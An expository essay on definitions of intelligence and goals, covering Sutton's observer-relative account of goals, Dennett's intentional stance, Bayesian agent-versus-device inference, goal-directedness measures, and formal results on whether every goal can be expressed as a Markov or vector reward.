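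Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, they argue, a definition need not mention them, and if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

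The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but the claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. It would hold if slow agents automatically scored lower. In this formula, however, the environment doesn't change until the agent moves, so a program that takes a century over each move scores as well as one that makes the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could replace K with a measure that includes running time, but that measure would count the running time of the environment's program, and the agent's own running time would still not affect its score.

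Block considers another kind of limit, which he takes from Newell and Simon. In many problems, each further step of looking ahead multiplies the work. If each step multiplies it by ten, six steps multiply it by a million. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. A supporter of purely behavioural definitions could therefore require sensible answers produced without such an explosion, which seems to exclude the lookup table.

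Block replies that this already gives up the behavioural definition, because it places a condition on the processing inside. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation is over, some compact version of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not, since our own methods may work only because the problems we face are short enough. He then imagines a computer that reproduces everything a person would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. Its work need not explode as the conversation goes on, but Block still denies that it is intelligent.

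Limits also affect how a designer should build an agent, because an agent with little memory or foresight may do better with an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal. Legg and Hutter accept that computing resources matter in practice. They call the amount of intelligence per unit of computing resources the "efficiency of intelligence" and describe improving it as a key goal of AI. If we keep efficiency separate from ability, we can compare AlphaZero and Stockfish at chess by reporting how well each plays, how much it computes per move, and how much computation went into preparing it, without first agreeing on how to combine the figures.

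## When a system has a goal

McCarthy's definition rates a system by its ability to achieve goals but gives no way to tell whether the system has any. A river reaches the sea and flows around most obstacles. If reaching the sea is its goal, the river is very good at achieving it, so we need a reason to deny that it has that goal.

Sutton took up this problem in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), the short essay in which he adopted McCarthy's definition. He thought most of the definition needed little explanation, but he asked what it means to have a goal, and how to tell a system that really has one from a system that only seems to. His answer is that having a goal lies in the relationship between the system and an observer, and isn't really a property of the system itself. A system achieves goals if the observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its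 mechanisms. Sutton uses "understand" to mean being able to predict and control the system.

His 2020 commentary in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* again describes a goal-achieving system as one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms", according to mkschleg's reading notes, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

### The thermostat

Sutton's main example is a household thermostat. Suppose someone sets hers to 20 degrees on a winter evening. By assuming that it is trying to keep the room at 20, she can predict that the heating will come on as the night gets colder and run for longer if she leaves a window open. She doesn't need to know how the thermostat works. Sutton would say that, for her, it has a goal.

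One morning the room is at 14 degrees and the furnace is off. Her way of predicting has failed, so she calls a repairer, who needs to know how the thermostat works. Sutton's earlier essay *Mind is About Information* (2001), which calls a thermostat "slightly mindlike", describes the mechanism. The air temperature slightly moves a piece of metal, which tips a small lump of mercury, which triggers the fire in the furnace. The repairer checks each link and finds that the metal has stuck. In Sutton's view, the thermostat has no goal for the repairer.

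This seems too strong. A stuck piece of metal follows the laws of physics as well as a free one does, so the repairer can't tell a broken thermostat from a working one without knowing what a thermostat is for. He probably uses the description of its goal to recognise that it is broken, and the physical description to find the fault.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought this was useful if it helped us understand, predict or repair the machine. His simplest example was the thermostat. We can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, but he thought its simplicity made it easier to see what we are doing when we ascribe a belief to it. He expected the practice to be most useful for things whose structure we only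 partly know.

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. Sutton would presumably reply that the difference is one of degree, since he says that a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals "to various degrees and in various senses".

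Sutton borrows his idea of an observer's stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three stances. In the intentional stance, we treat a thing "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern what it does (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). In the physical stance, we predict what it will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the design stance, we predict that it will do what its designer built it to do.

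Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but often there is no point. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because describing it as reacting ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as having a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

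### Does knowing the mechanism remove the goal?

Sutton's other example is a chess computer. A weak player does best to assume that it is trying to checkmate him. Its programmer, who knows that it doesn't look very far ahead, may predict and beat it more easily by thinking about how it works. In that case, the program has a goal from the player's point of view but not from the programmer's. Since intelligence is part of the ability to achieve goals, the program is also intelligent only from the player's point of view.

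This is harder to accept about people than about chess programs. Suppose a neuroscientist understood a woman's brain so well that he could predict everything she said from its chemistry. She would then have no goals or intelligence relative to him, although she had not changed.

Part of the answer is that a mechanical description has to be more useful than a description in terms of goals, and it can exist without being more useful. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. Sutton's programmer has an advantage only because her program is shallow. Deep Blue's engineers also knew how it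 worked, but they couldn't carry out its search in their heads.

A pragmatist can add that a fact may depend on an observer even though the observer doesn't get to choose it. Whether a suitcase is too heavy depends on who has to lift it, but the traveller can't make it lighter by changing her mind. Similarly, once we fix what the householder knows and what she wants to predict, there is a right answer about which description works better for her. Sutton seems to have something like this in mind when he asks readers, in a list of principles about intelligence, to take "is" as shorthand for "is well thought of as". On this reading, "the thermostat has a goal" means that we gain something by thinking of it as having one.

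Dennett went further, arguing that Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone would still miss something real. A stockbroker who decides to buy shares could place the order in countless physically different ways. The Martians could predict each movement of her fingers or lips, but they wouldn't see what all those ways had in common. If Dennett is right, the woman still has her goals even though the neuroscientist no longer needs them to predict what she does.

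Sutton had earlier relied on a test that depends much less on the observer. In the 2001 essay, he cites a comparison by the psychologist William James. An air bubble that rises through water into an upturned jar stays there, while a frog may get stuck under the jar for a while but keeps trying until it finds a way round. For James, the mark of a mind was that it varies its means to reach a fixed end. Whether the frog gets out does not depend on how much an observer knows about frogs. The test also gives us a reason to deny that the river has a goal, because water that runs into a hollow stays there, like the bubble, even if a short climb would lead to the sea.

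The word "usefully" causes another problem for the 2016 definition. A description is useful if it serves somebody's purposes, and a purpose is a goal, so Sutton explains goals by referring to observers who already have them. He could avoid this circularity by relying on prediction alone, because a computer can work out which of two descriptions predicts better, and we don't have to suppose that it wants anything.

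### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues wrote a program that is an observer of this kind. It receives the path of a triangle through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and calculates the probability that the triangle is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than what they call a device, which only reacts.

A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it, which can be a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing. This makes 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each, a device could follow any of 4²⁴ rules, which is more than 10¹⁴. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It usually takes a best step towards its balloon but sometimes makes a mistake. A device can also depart from its rule.

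The program starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely. It works out how probable the observed moves would be for a device, averaged over all the rules, and for an agent, averaged over all the goals. Then it applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

For example, if the moves had a probability of 0.03 for an agent and 0.01 for a device, the triangle would be an agent with probability 0.03/0.04, or 75 per cent. The probabilities of long paths are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative natural logarithms, where a lower score means a better explanation.

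| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, at 92 per cent |

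The gap of about 6.9 on the second path means that an agent is more than 900 times as likely as a device. The triangle on the third path wastes 30 steps but still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be unlikely to reach it.

The result for the path with the change of direction depends on whether agents are assumed to keep the same goal throughout. The agent's score of 30.3 comes from a version of the program that allows agents to change goals occasionally. If they can't, the score is 92.1, and the device becomes the better explanation. Two observers can therefore watch the same path and disagree about whether the triangle is an agent, only because one of them expects agents to change goals. Orseau and colleagues describe the probability as subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

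Their method also helps with the neuroscientist. In a more general version, each description gets a weight that falls with its length, much as in Legg and Hutter's measure. If computing time is ignored, anyone can turn an agent into a device by adding a fixed piece of program that works out which actions serve a given goal. This adds the same length for every agent, so a description in terms of goals can be shorter by at most that amount. The limit is much weaker if the observer also counts computing time. Goals are therefore especially useful to observers with limited computing power, which includes all real observers.

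### Scoring a mouse

Instead of asking whether something is an agent, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly its behaviour points towards a particular goal. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees which side it is on. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

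1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. Describe how mice with this goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else about them as possible. Such a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β (beta) measures competence. If β is 0, p is 0.5 and the mouse is guessing. As β grows, p approaches 1.
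3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives p = 0.8.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the mouse does, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss. For the model it is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and for the coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so it also scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, because missing it every time is as unlikely to happen by chance as getting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score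 instead.

They also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in one corner. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agent was still behaving optimally. An agent can reach a larger goal in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

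MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on Dennett's idea, but it doesn't test Sutton's definition. Sutton compares outcomes with mechanisms as a guide to what a system does, whereas the measure compares them with random guessing. Suppose a room is too cold as often as it is too warm, and the thermostat always switches the heating the right way. The thermostat scores 0.69, as high as the best mouse, although both Dennett and Orseau and colleagues treat thermostats as a borderline case. Even a dropped stone would score 0.69 for the goal of getting lower if a researcher modelled it as choosing between up and down.

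The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence about a particular goal, and warn that a low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also takes the view that the observer's choices matter.

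*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) takes an approach closer to James's example of the frog, identifying agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the heating signal turned on the air conditioning, a thermostat in a cold room would go on making the room colder. It fails the test, while an animal that learned from the result would pass. But if we count the thermostat and the engineer who designs it as one system, that system would adapt, so we still have to decide where the system's boundary lies. MacDermott and colleagues object that this method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label by hand which variables describe mechanisms. But they see an advantage in changing the situation, which might distinguish a system's true goal from one that merely fits its behaviour so far.

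### Whether language models have goals

In his interview with Patel, Sutton denies that large language models have goals, which amounts to denying that they are intelligent. He says, in a passage that the newsletter Moontower reprints, "You have to have goals or you're just a behaving system." He already held this view of intelligence in 2023, when the first insight he listed for his Stanford talk was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, not the ability to mimic people.

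The denial is hard to reconcile with his own definition. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter can predict its answer far better by assuming it is trying to translate the letter than by studying the billions of numbers inside it. The same is largely true for engineers, as it was with AlphaGo. By the 2016 definition, therefore, language models have goals from almost everyone's point of view.

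Sutton could answer that the model is better described as writing what a person would have written, which refers to neither mechanisms nor outcomes. People write in pursuit of goals, so a good imitator of people will also seem to have goals. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only where the people did badly. For example, an observer who thought that the robot copying its operator wanted as many cans as possible would wrongly expect it to recharge. Researchers can test whether a language model still pursues the outcome when imitating people would lead to a different one, and the answer may differ between models and tasks.

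The mouse example shows that Sutton was too quick to reject Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction is itself a goal. Sutton argued that the predictions don't influence the tokens, but the mouse doesn't influence where the cheese is either, only whether it gets the cheese. Similarly, a model in training can't change the next word of a text, but it does affect whether its guess is right. The mouse can see the cheese, while the model sees only the earlier words, but the calculation is the same when those words determine the next one. A model that picks the right one of two equally common answers 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19.

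This supports Patel only weakly, since a thermostat scores higher. His suggestion also explains little about a model in use, because when a chatbot answers a question, there is no existing text for its next word to match.

Sutton's better argument is that the models never learn how the world responds to them. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), a paper in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy*, supports a similar distinction. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to produce better outputs for individual inputs. Both kinds of system learn to select outputs in response to inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But only a reinforcement learner learns to use the effects of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a whole episode. The paper concludes that reinforcement learners are agents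 and supervised learners are not.

By this standard, training on existing text does not produce an agent, because the text supplies the right next word at every step regardless of what the model guessed before. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can produce one, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, and the reward depends on the result of the whole sequence. This fits Sutton's concession to Patel about such models, and it makes his denial much more convincing for models trained only to predict text than for those also trained with reinforcement learning.

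Scoring a language model on the words it produces would tell us little about such a goal because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For a model that writes software, it would be better to score whether the finished program works. A researcher could then block the model's usual method and see whether it finds another.

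## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

MacDermott and colleagues could score the mouse only after writing its goal as numbers. That was easy because the mouse had one choice to make and wanted only one thing. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, we could do the same for any goal, because every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

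Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. The computer scientist Michael Littman lectured on it in 2017, and Sutton and Barto included it in their 2018 textbook. Abel and Herrmann (2025) quoted it in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh.

The reward hypothesis is that every goal has a matching reward. People easily confuse it with Silver and colleagues' 2021 claim that reward is enough for intelligence. The hypothesis could be true even if no agent ever learned anything from its rewards. And if some goals had no matching reward, reward could still be enough for intelligence, as long as agents could become intelligent by pursuing goals that do have one.

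McCarthy's definition gives the hypothesis its importance for AI. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the definition is right and every goal amounts to maximising some reward, then anyone who fully solved the problem of maximising reward would have succeeded at building AI. A goal that no reward can express would leave a gap in this argument, because nobody could give that goal to an agent, even one that was excellent at maximising reward.

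### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues set out to specify exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories. These include preferences between gambles on histories, because an agent usually can't be sure what will happen. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as those preferences do. The paper mainly considers Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action. A Markov reward can express a goal only if the preferences meet five conditions. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four of them in the 1940s.

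Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, the agent judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. A judge who wants to be both just and merciful may fail this condition, because she may think that neither of two sentences is better without thinking that they are equally good.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose three engineers vote on what a household robot should do. One ranks cleaning above cooking above gardening, another ranks cooking above gardening above cleaning, and the third ranks gardening above cleaning above cooking. A majority then prefers cleaning to cooking, cooking to gardening, and gardening to cleaning, which violates transitivity. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because each task would need a higher number than the next one in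 the cycle.

Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities. Limits on averages can break this rule. Suppose the can-collecting robot should bring in as many cans as possible but may use no more than 10 units of power on average.

| Plan | Average cans | Average power | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
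| A | 5 | 10 | yes |
| B | 8 | 12 | no |
| A or stay idle, by coin toss | 2.5 | 5 | yes |
| B or stay idle, by coin toss | 4 | 6 | yes |

Plan A is better than plan B because plan B exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all, plan B comes within the limit and collects more cans, so plan B becomes the better one.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a designer wants as many cans as possible but thinks that no number of cans justifies any risk of injuring someone. Let A be ten cans, B five cans and C an injury. A gamble with any chance of C is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is simply A, which is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Few designers can hold this view consistently, though, because a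 robot that moves at all might hurt somebody.

Bowling and colleagues added a condition about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The preference between them may become weaker, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it must not reverse or become stronger. The factor can depend on the experience but not on the futures. This seems to require a way of measuring how strong a preference is, and gambles provide one:

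1/(1+γ) × (t, then A) + γ/(1+γ) × B ~ 1/(1+γ) × (t, then B) + γ/(1+γ) × A

The fractions are probabilities, γ stands for γ(t), and ~ means "is exactly as good as". When γ is 1, both probabilities are a half. The agent then has an equal chance of a good future and a bad one, and it must not care whether a dull hour comes before the good future or the bad one.

A tourist who wants to see two museums can break this condition. She slightly prefers the art museum to the science museum, but after visiting the art museum she would rather see the science museum next. Adding the same visit before both options reverses her preference between them.

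The theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where u is the utility of a history, h is the rest of the history after t, and better gambles are exactly those with higher expected u. This is the ordinary return, worked out backwards from the end, except that the discount can vary from one experience to the next. A fixed discount is a special case. Silviu Pitis had argued in 2019 that it can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

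Bowling and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the reward hypothesis as Sutton stated it. In its Markov form, it is true if all genuine goals meet the five conditions. A defender can say that the three engineers haven't agreed on a goal. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to the psychological experiments of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. They say that a person's behaviour is distinct from her goals. This reply works well for circular preferences, but it fails for the tourist, who knows what she wants and isn't making a mistake.

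### Alice, Bob and the two states

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had looked for tasks that Markov rewards can't express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must write a reward for Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice's task can take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than the rest.
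- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

For each form, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One of them is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Alice would be happy with all north, all south, all east or all west, but no Markov reward she could choose makes all four of these policies better than every policy that mixes directions.

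In the simplest case, the environment alternates between state 1 and state 2 whatever Bob does. In each state he can do a or b, and his task is to act differently in the two states. The acceptable policies are therefore (a, b), which means doing a in state 1 and b in state 2, and (b, a), which is the reverse. V(a, b) is the value of the policy (a, b) starting from state 1.

A Markov reward pays a certain amount for each action in each state, regardless of what Bob does in the other state. The value of a policy is therefore a sum of two separate parts:

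V(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

With a discount of γ, f(x) is the reward for x in state 1 divided by 1 − γ², and g(y) is γ times the reward for y in state 2, also divided by 1 − γ². Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

V(a, b) + V(b, a) = f(a) + g(b) + f(b) + g(a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b)

If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, the left side would be greater than the right side. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the task violates the condition about time, because taking action a now changes which action is better next.

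Alice can still get Bob to behave acceptably. If she gives him a reward of 1 for a in state 1 and 1 for b in state 2, he will learn (a, b). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that any policy that depends only on the state and involves no chance is optimal under some Markov reward. But Alice's reward doesn't express her task, and this matters if Bob becomes unable to do a in state 1. He will then do b in both states, which earns him 1 on every other step. Doing b in state 1 and a in state 2 would have satisfied Alice, but it earns him nothing.

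Skalse and Abate think a reward should rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first. In a complicated environment the learner will probably never find the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect policies it does find has to be correct too.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such failures are. For each setting, they generated 200 random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the tasks but not all. They could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, and more when Alice didn't require those policies to be equally good, only better than every unacceptable one. These results show that the failures aren't limited to contrived examples, but they don't show how often a designer would meet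 one, because real designers don't choose tasks at random.

An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward when one exists and detect when none does. McGill lecture slides on the 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that coming up with the right reward is "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances. Those circumstances are demanding, because Alice needs a complete description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. With four states and three actions, there are only 81 deterministic policies to consider, but with ten states and four actions, there are more than a million.

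### Letting the reward see the past

Alice can express Bob's task if the reward may depend on what he did before. She gives him a reward of 1 whenever his action differs from his previous one. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 on every step after the first, for a return of 9 when γ is 0.9, and the other two earn nothing. She can turn this into a Markov reward by including Bob's last action in the state, which increases the number of states from two to four. This follows Sutton and Barto's advice to expand a state that leaves out something relevant.

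The same method works for every goal that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, including the tourist's. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each new experience as the change it makes to the utility of the whole history:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. With such rewards, the reward hypothesis follows immediately from the theorem of the 1940s.

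Including past actions in the state takes memory. If Bob has two actions to choose from and the reward depends on his last ten choices, the number of states grows by a factor of about a thousand. If it depends on his last twenty, the factor is about a million. Bob has to learn what to do in each of these states, and he may never see most of them twice. In the general case, the reward depends on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to compute it. Abel and colleagues left such rewards out of their study partly because they doubted that an agent could reasonably learn from them.

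Abel and colleagues describe reward as a measure of immediate worth, like the cost of a solar panel. The hypothesis also becomes less interesting if the reward is instead the change in the utility of everything that has happened so far, because the designer then has to specify the whole utility function first, and translating it into rewards adds very little.

Many tasks need only a little memory. Bob's reward has to store only one action, however long he goes on. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of specifying goals, including reward machines, which give the reward a small memory, and temporal logic, in which a designer writes statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the door". The paper also uses a two-state environment with four policies, and both methods can produce an ordering of those policies that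 no Markov reward can.

### One number or several

Other critics object to using a single number as the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives. An animal, for example, has to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and the need to reproduce. The paper says the reward should be a vector, a list with one number for each objective.

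Silver and colleagues had written that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that no weighting will select certain compromises. Suppose a household robot can do 10 units of good for Ann and none for Ben, 10 for Ben and none for Ann, or 4 for each. If Ann's share has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and Ben's has a weight of 1 − w, the three outcomes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the unequal outcomes always scores at least 5. The balanced outcome therefore never scores highest, even if the designer thinks it is clearly the best.

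But the designer doesn't have to use a weighted sum. If she scores each outcome by the smaller of its two numbers, the scores are 0, 0 and 4, and the balanced outcome wins. Multiplying the two numbers also works, with scores of 0, 0 and 16. The example is therefore a good argument against weighted sums, but not against scoring outcomes with a single number.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic orderings, in which one objective has absolute priority and the others only break ties. If the main objective can vary continuously, no single number can represent such an ordering, but with a limited number of levels it is easy. For example, if a robot never collects more than 99 cans, then 100 × (safety level) + (cans) puts safety first whenever outcomes are certain. The formula fails when there is risk, because a 2 per cent chance of dropping one safety level lowers the expected score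 by only 2 points, which three extra cans outweigh. Absolute priority for safety conflicts with continuity here, as it does for the designer who accepts no risk of injury.

Using the smaller of two numbers can also require a reward that depends on the past. Suppose the robot does its good in small portions throughout the afternoon. Whether the next portion should go to Ann or Ben depends on who has received less so far. Skalse and Abate prove in general that, without adding anything to the state, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking.

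When chance is involved, a designer can care about average shares or actual shares. If the robot tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), Ann and Ben can each expect 5 on average. A designer who wants to maximize the smaller average will prefer the coin toss to (4, 4). A designer who cares about the smaller share in each actual outcome will give the toss a score of 0, because someone always ends up with nothing. A single reward can express concern for actual shares, though this requires memory. It can't express concern for average shares, because that concern violates independence. The first designer considers the two unequal outcomes equally good but prefers a toss between them to either one. This preference isn't obviously irrational, since a parent with one toy and two children may well prefer to toss a coin.

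Vector rewards can express some of these goals without any memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. Two rewards are enough in Bob's case if he has to keep the value of each at zero or above. With γ at 0.9, the first reward gives 0.9 for a in state 1 and 1 for a in state 2, and the negatives of those amounts for b. The second reward reverses all the signs. Discounting reduces the 1 in state 2 to 0.9, so the amounts cancel for both acceptable policies, and each has a value of zero on both rewards. If Bob always does a or always does b, one of the two values is negative. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra expressive power always comes from breaking at least one of their conditions.

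Vamplew and colleagues find further support in biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has given animals separate systems for hunger, thirst, pain and social contact. These systems work at different speeds, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait hours or days. They conclude that a single reward signal couldn't combine them. This doesn't follow, because a single signal could depend on the state of the animal's body and give pain more weight when it is severe.

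Their argument about learning is stronger. A robot that keeps separate records of cans and power can adjust quickly when power becomes expensive. A robot that has seen only their weighted sum can't tell how much came from each, so it has to learn again. Vectors therefore have a practical advantage even for goals that a single number can express.

Vamplew and colleagues also claim that vector rewards are safer. They argue that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, developers shouldn't use one, because the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable. That risk would remain even if every goal could be expressed as a reward, because designers could still choose the wrong reward. Separate rewards might make conflicts between objectives easier to notice, but they can't protect an objective that everyone forgot to include.

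### Risk, and what could have happened

Silver and colleagues also wrote that a single reward can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Whether this is true depends on how much information the reward can be based on. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it, but a cautious designer may prefer the certain 5.

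Economists usually represent caution by applying a function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 1.66, so the agent takes the 5. If the agent has already collected 100, however, the certain option scores √105, or 10.247, and the gamble scores the average of √111 and √100, or 10.268, so the agent takes the gamble. The right choice depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward can't reflect that amount unless the state includes it. This kind of caution meets the four older conditions and violates only the one about time.

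Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order must give returns that differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant. These differences don't affect an agent's attitude to risk, so a designer can't make the agent more cautious by switching to another Markov reward that ranks sequences in the same order. There are exceptions in some environments where many sequences are impossible, but the designer has to know the environment in detail to use them.

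Some attitudes to risk violate independence, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express them. The best-known example is from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89 per cent chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared result should make no difference, so anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

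*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites this paradox in claiming that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That claim is too broad, because the square-root example is risk-averse and satisfies independence. A defender of the reward hypothesis can also argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing. If these are different outcomes, the choices no longer conflict with independence. But the value of an outcome then depends on what else the agent could have had, which an ordinary reward doesn't reflect.

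Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their main example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The agent never has to go back, but it mustn't lose the ability to. A designer who knows a building could list the rooms that have no way back and subtract 1 from the robot's reward whenever it enters one. If someone then changes a lock, the list is wrong and the reward expresses a different task.

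Skalse and Abate prove that for any one environment, some ordinary reward matches a given modal task, but no single ordinary reward matches it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They consider the first half of this result of little use, because the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody fully knows. Modal tasks are also useful in practice, since a robot trained in a simulator will be safer if it avoids states from which an accident could easily happen, and not only those in which the simulator predicts one.

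These results concern one way of specifying goals, and agents may still be able to learn without it. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms that learn certain multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. These algorithms use more than a single Markov reward, so they are counterexamples to a strict reading of the reward hypothesis, but they are consistent with the broader idea that agents can learn goals by interacting with an environment.

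### Values without a common measure

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan are more concerned about completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball. It has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. There may be no respect in which we can compare happiness and justice overall, or a walk on the beach and a good breakfast. But a reward has to give each of them a number, and any two numbers are comparable.

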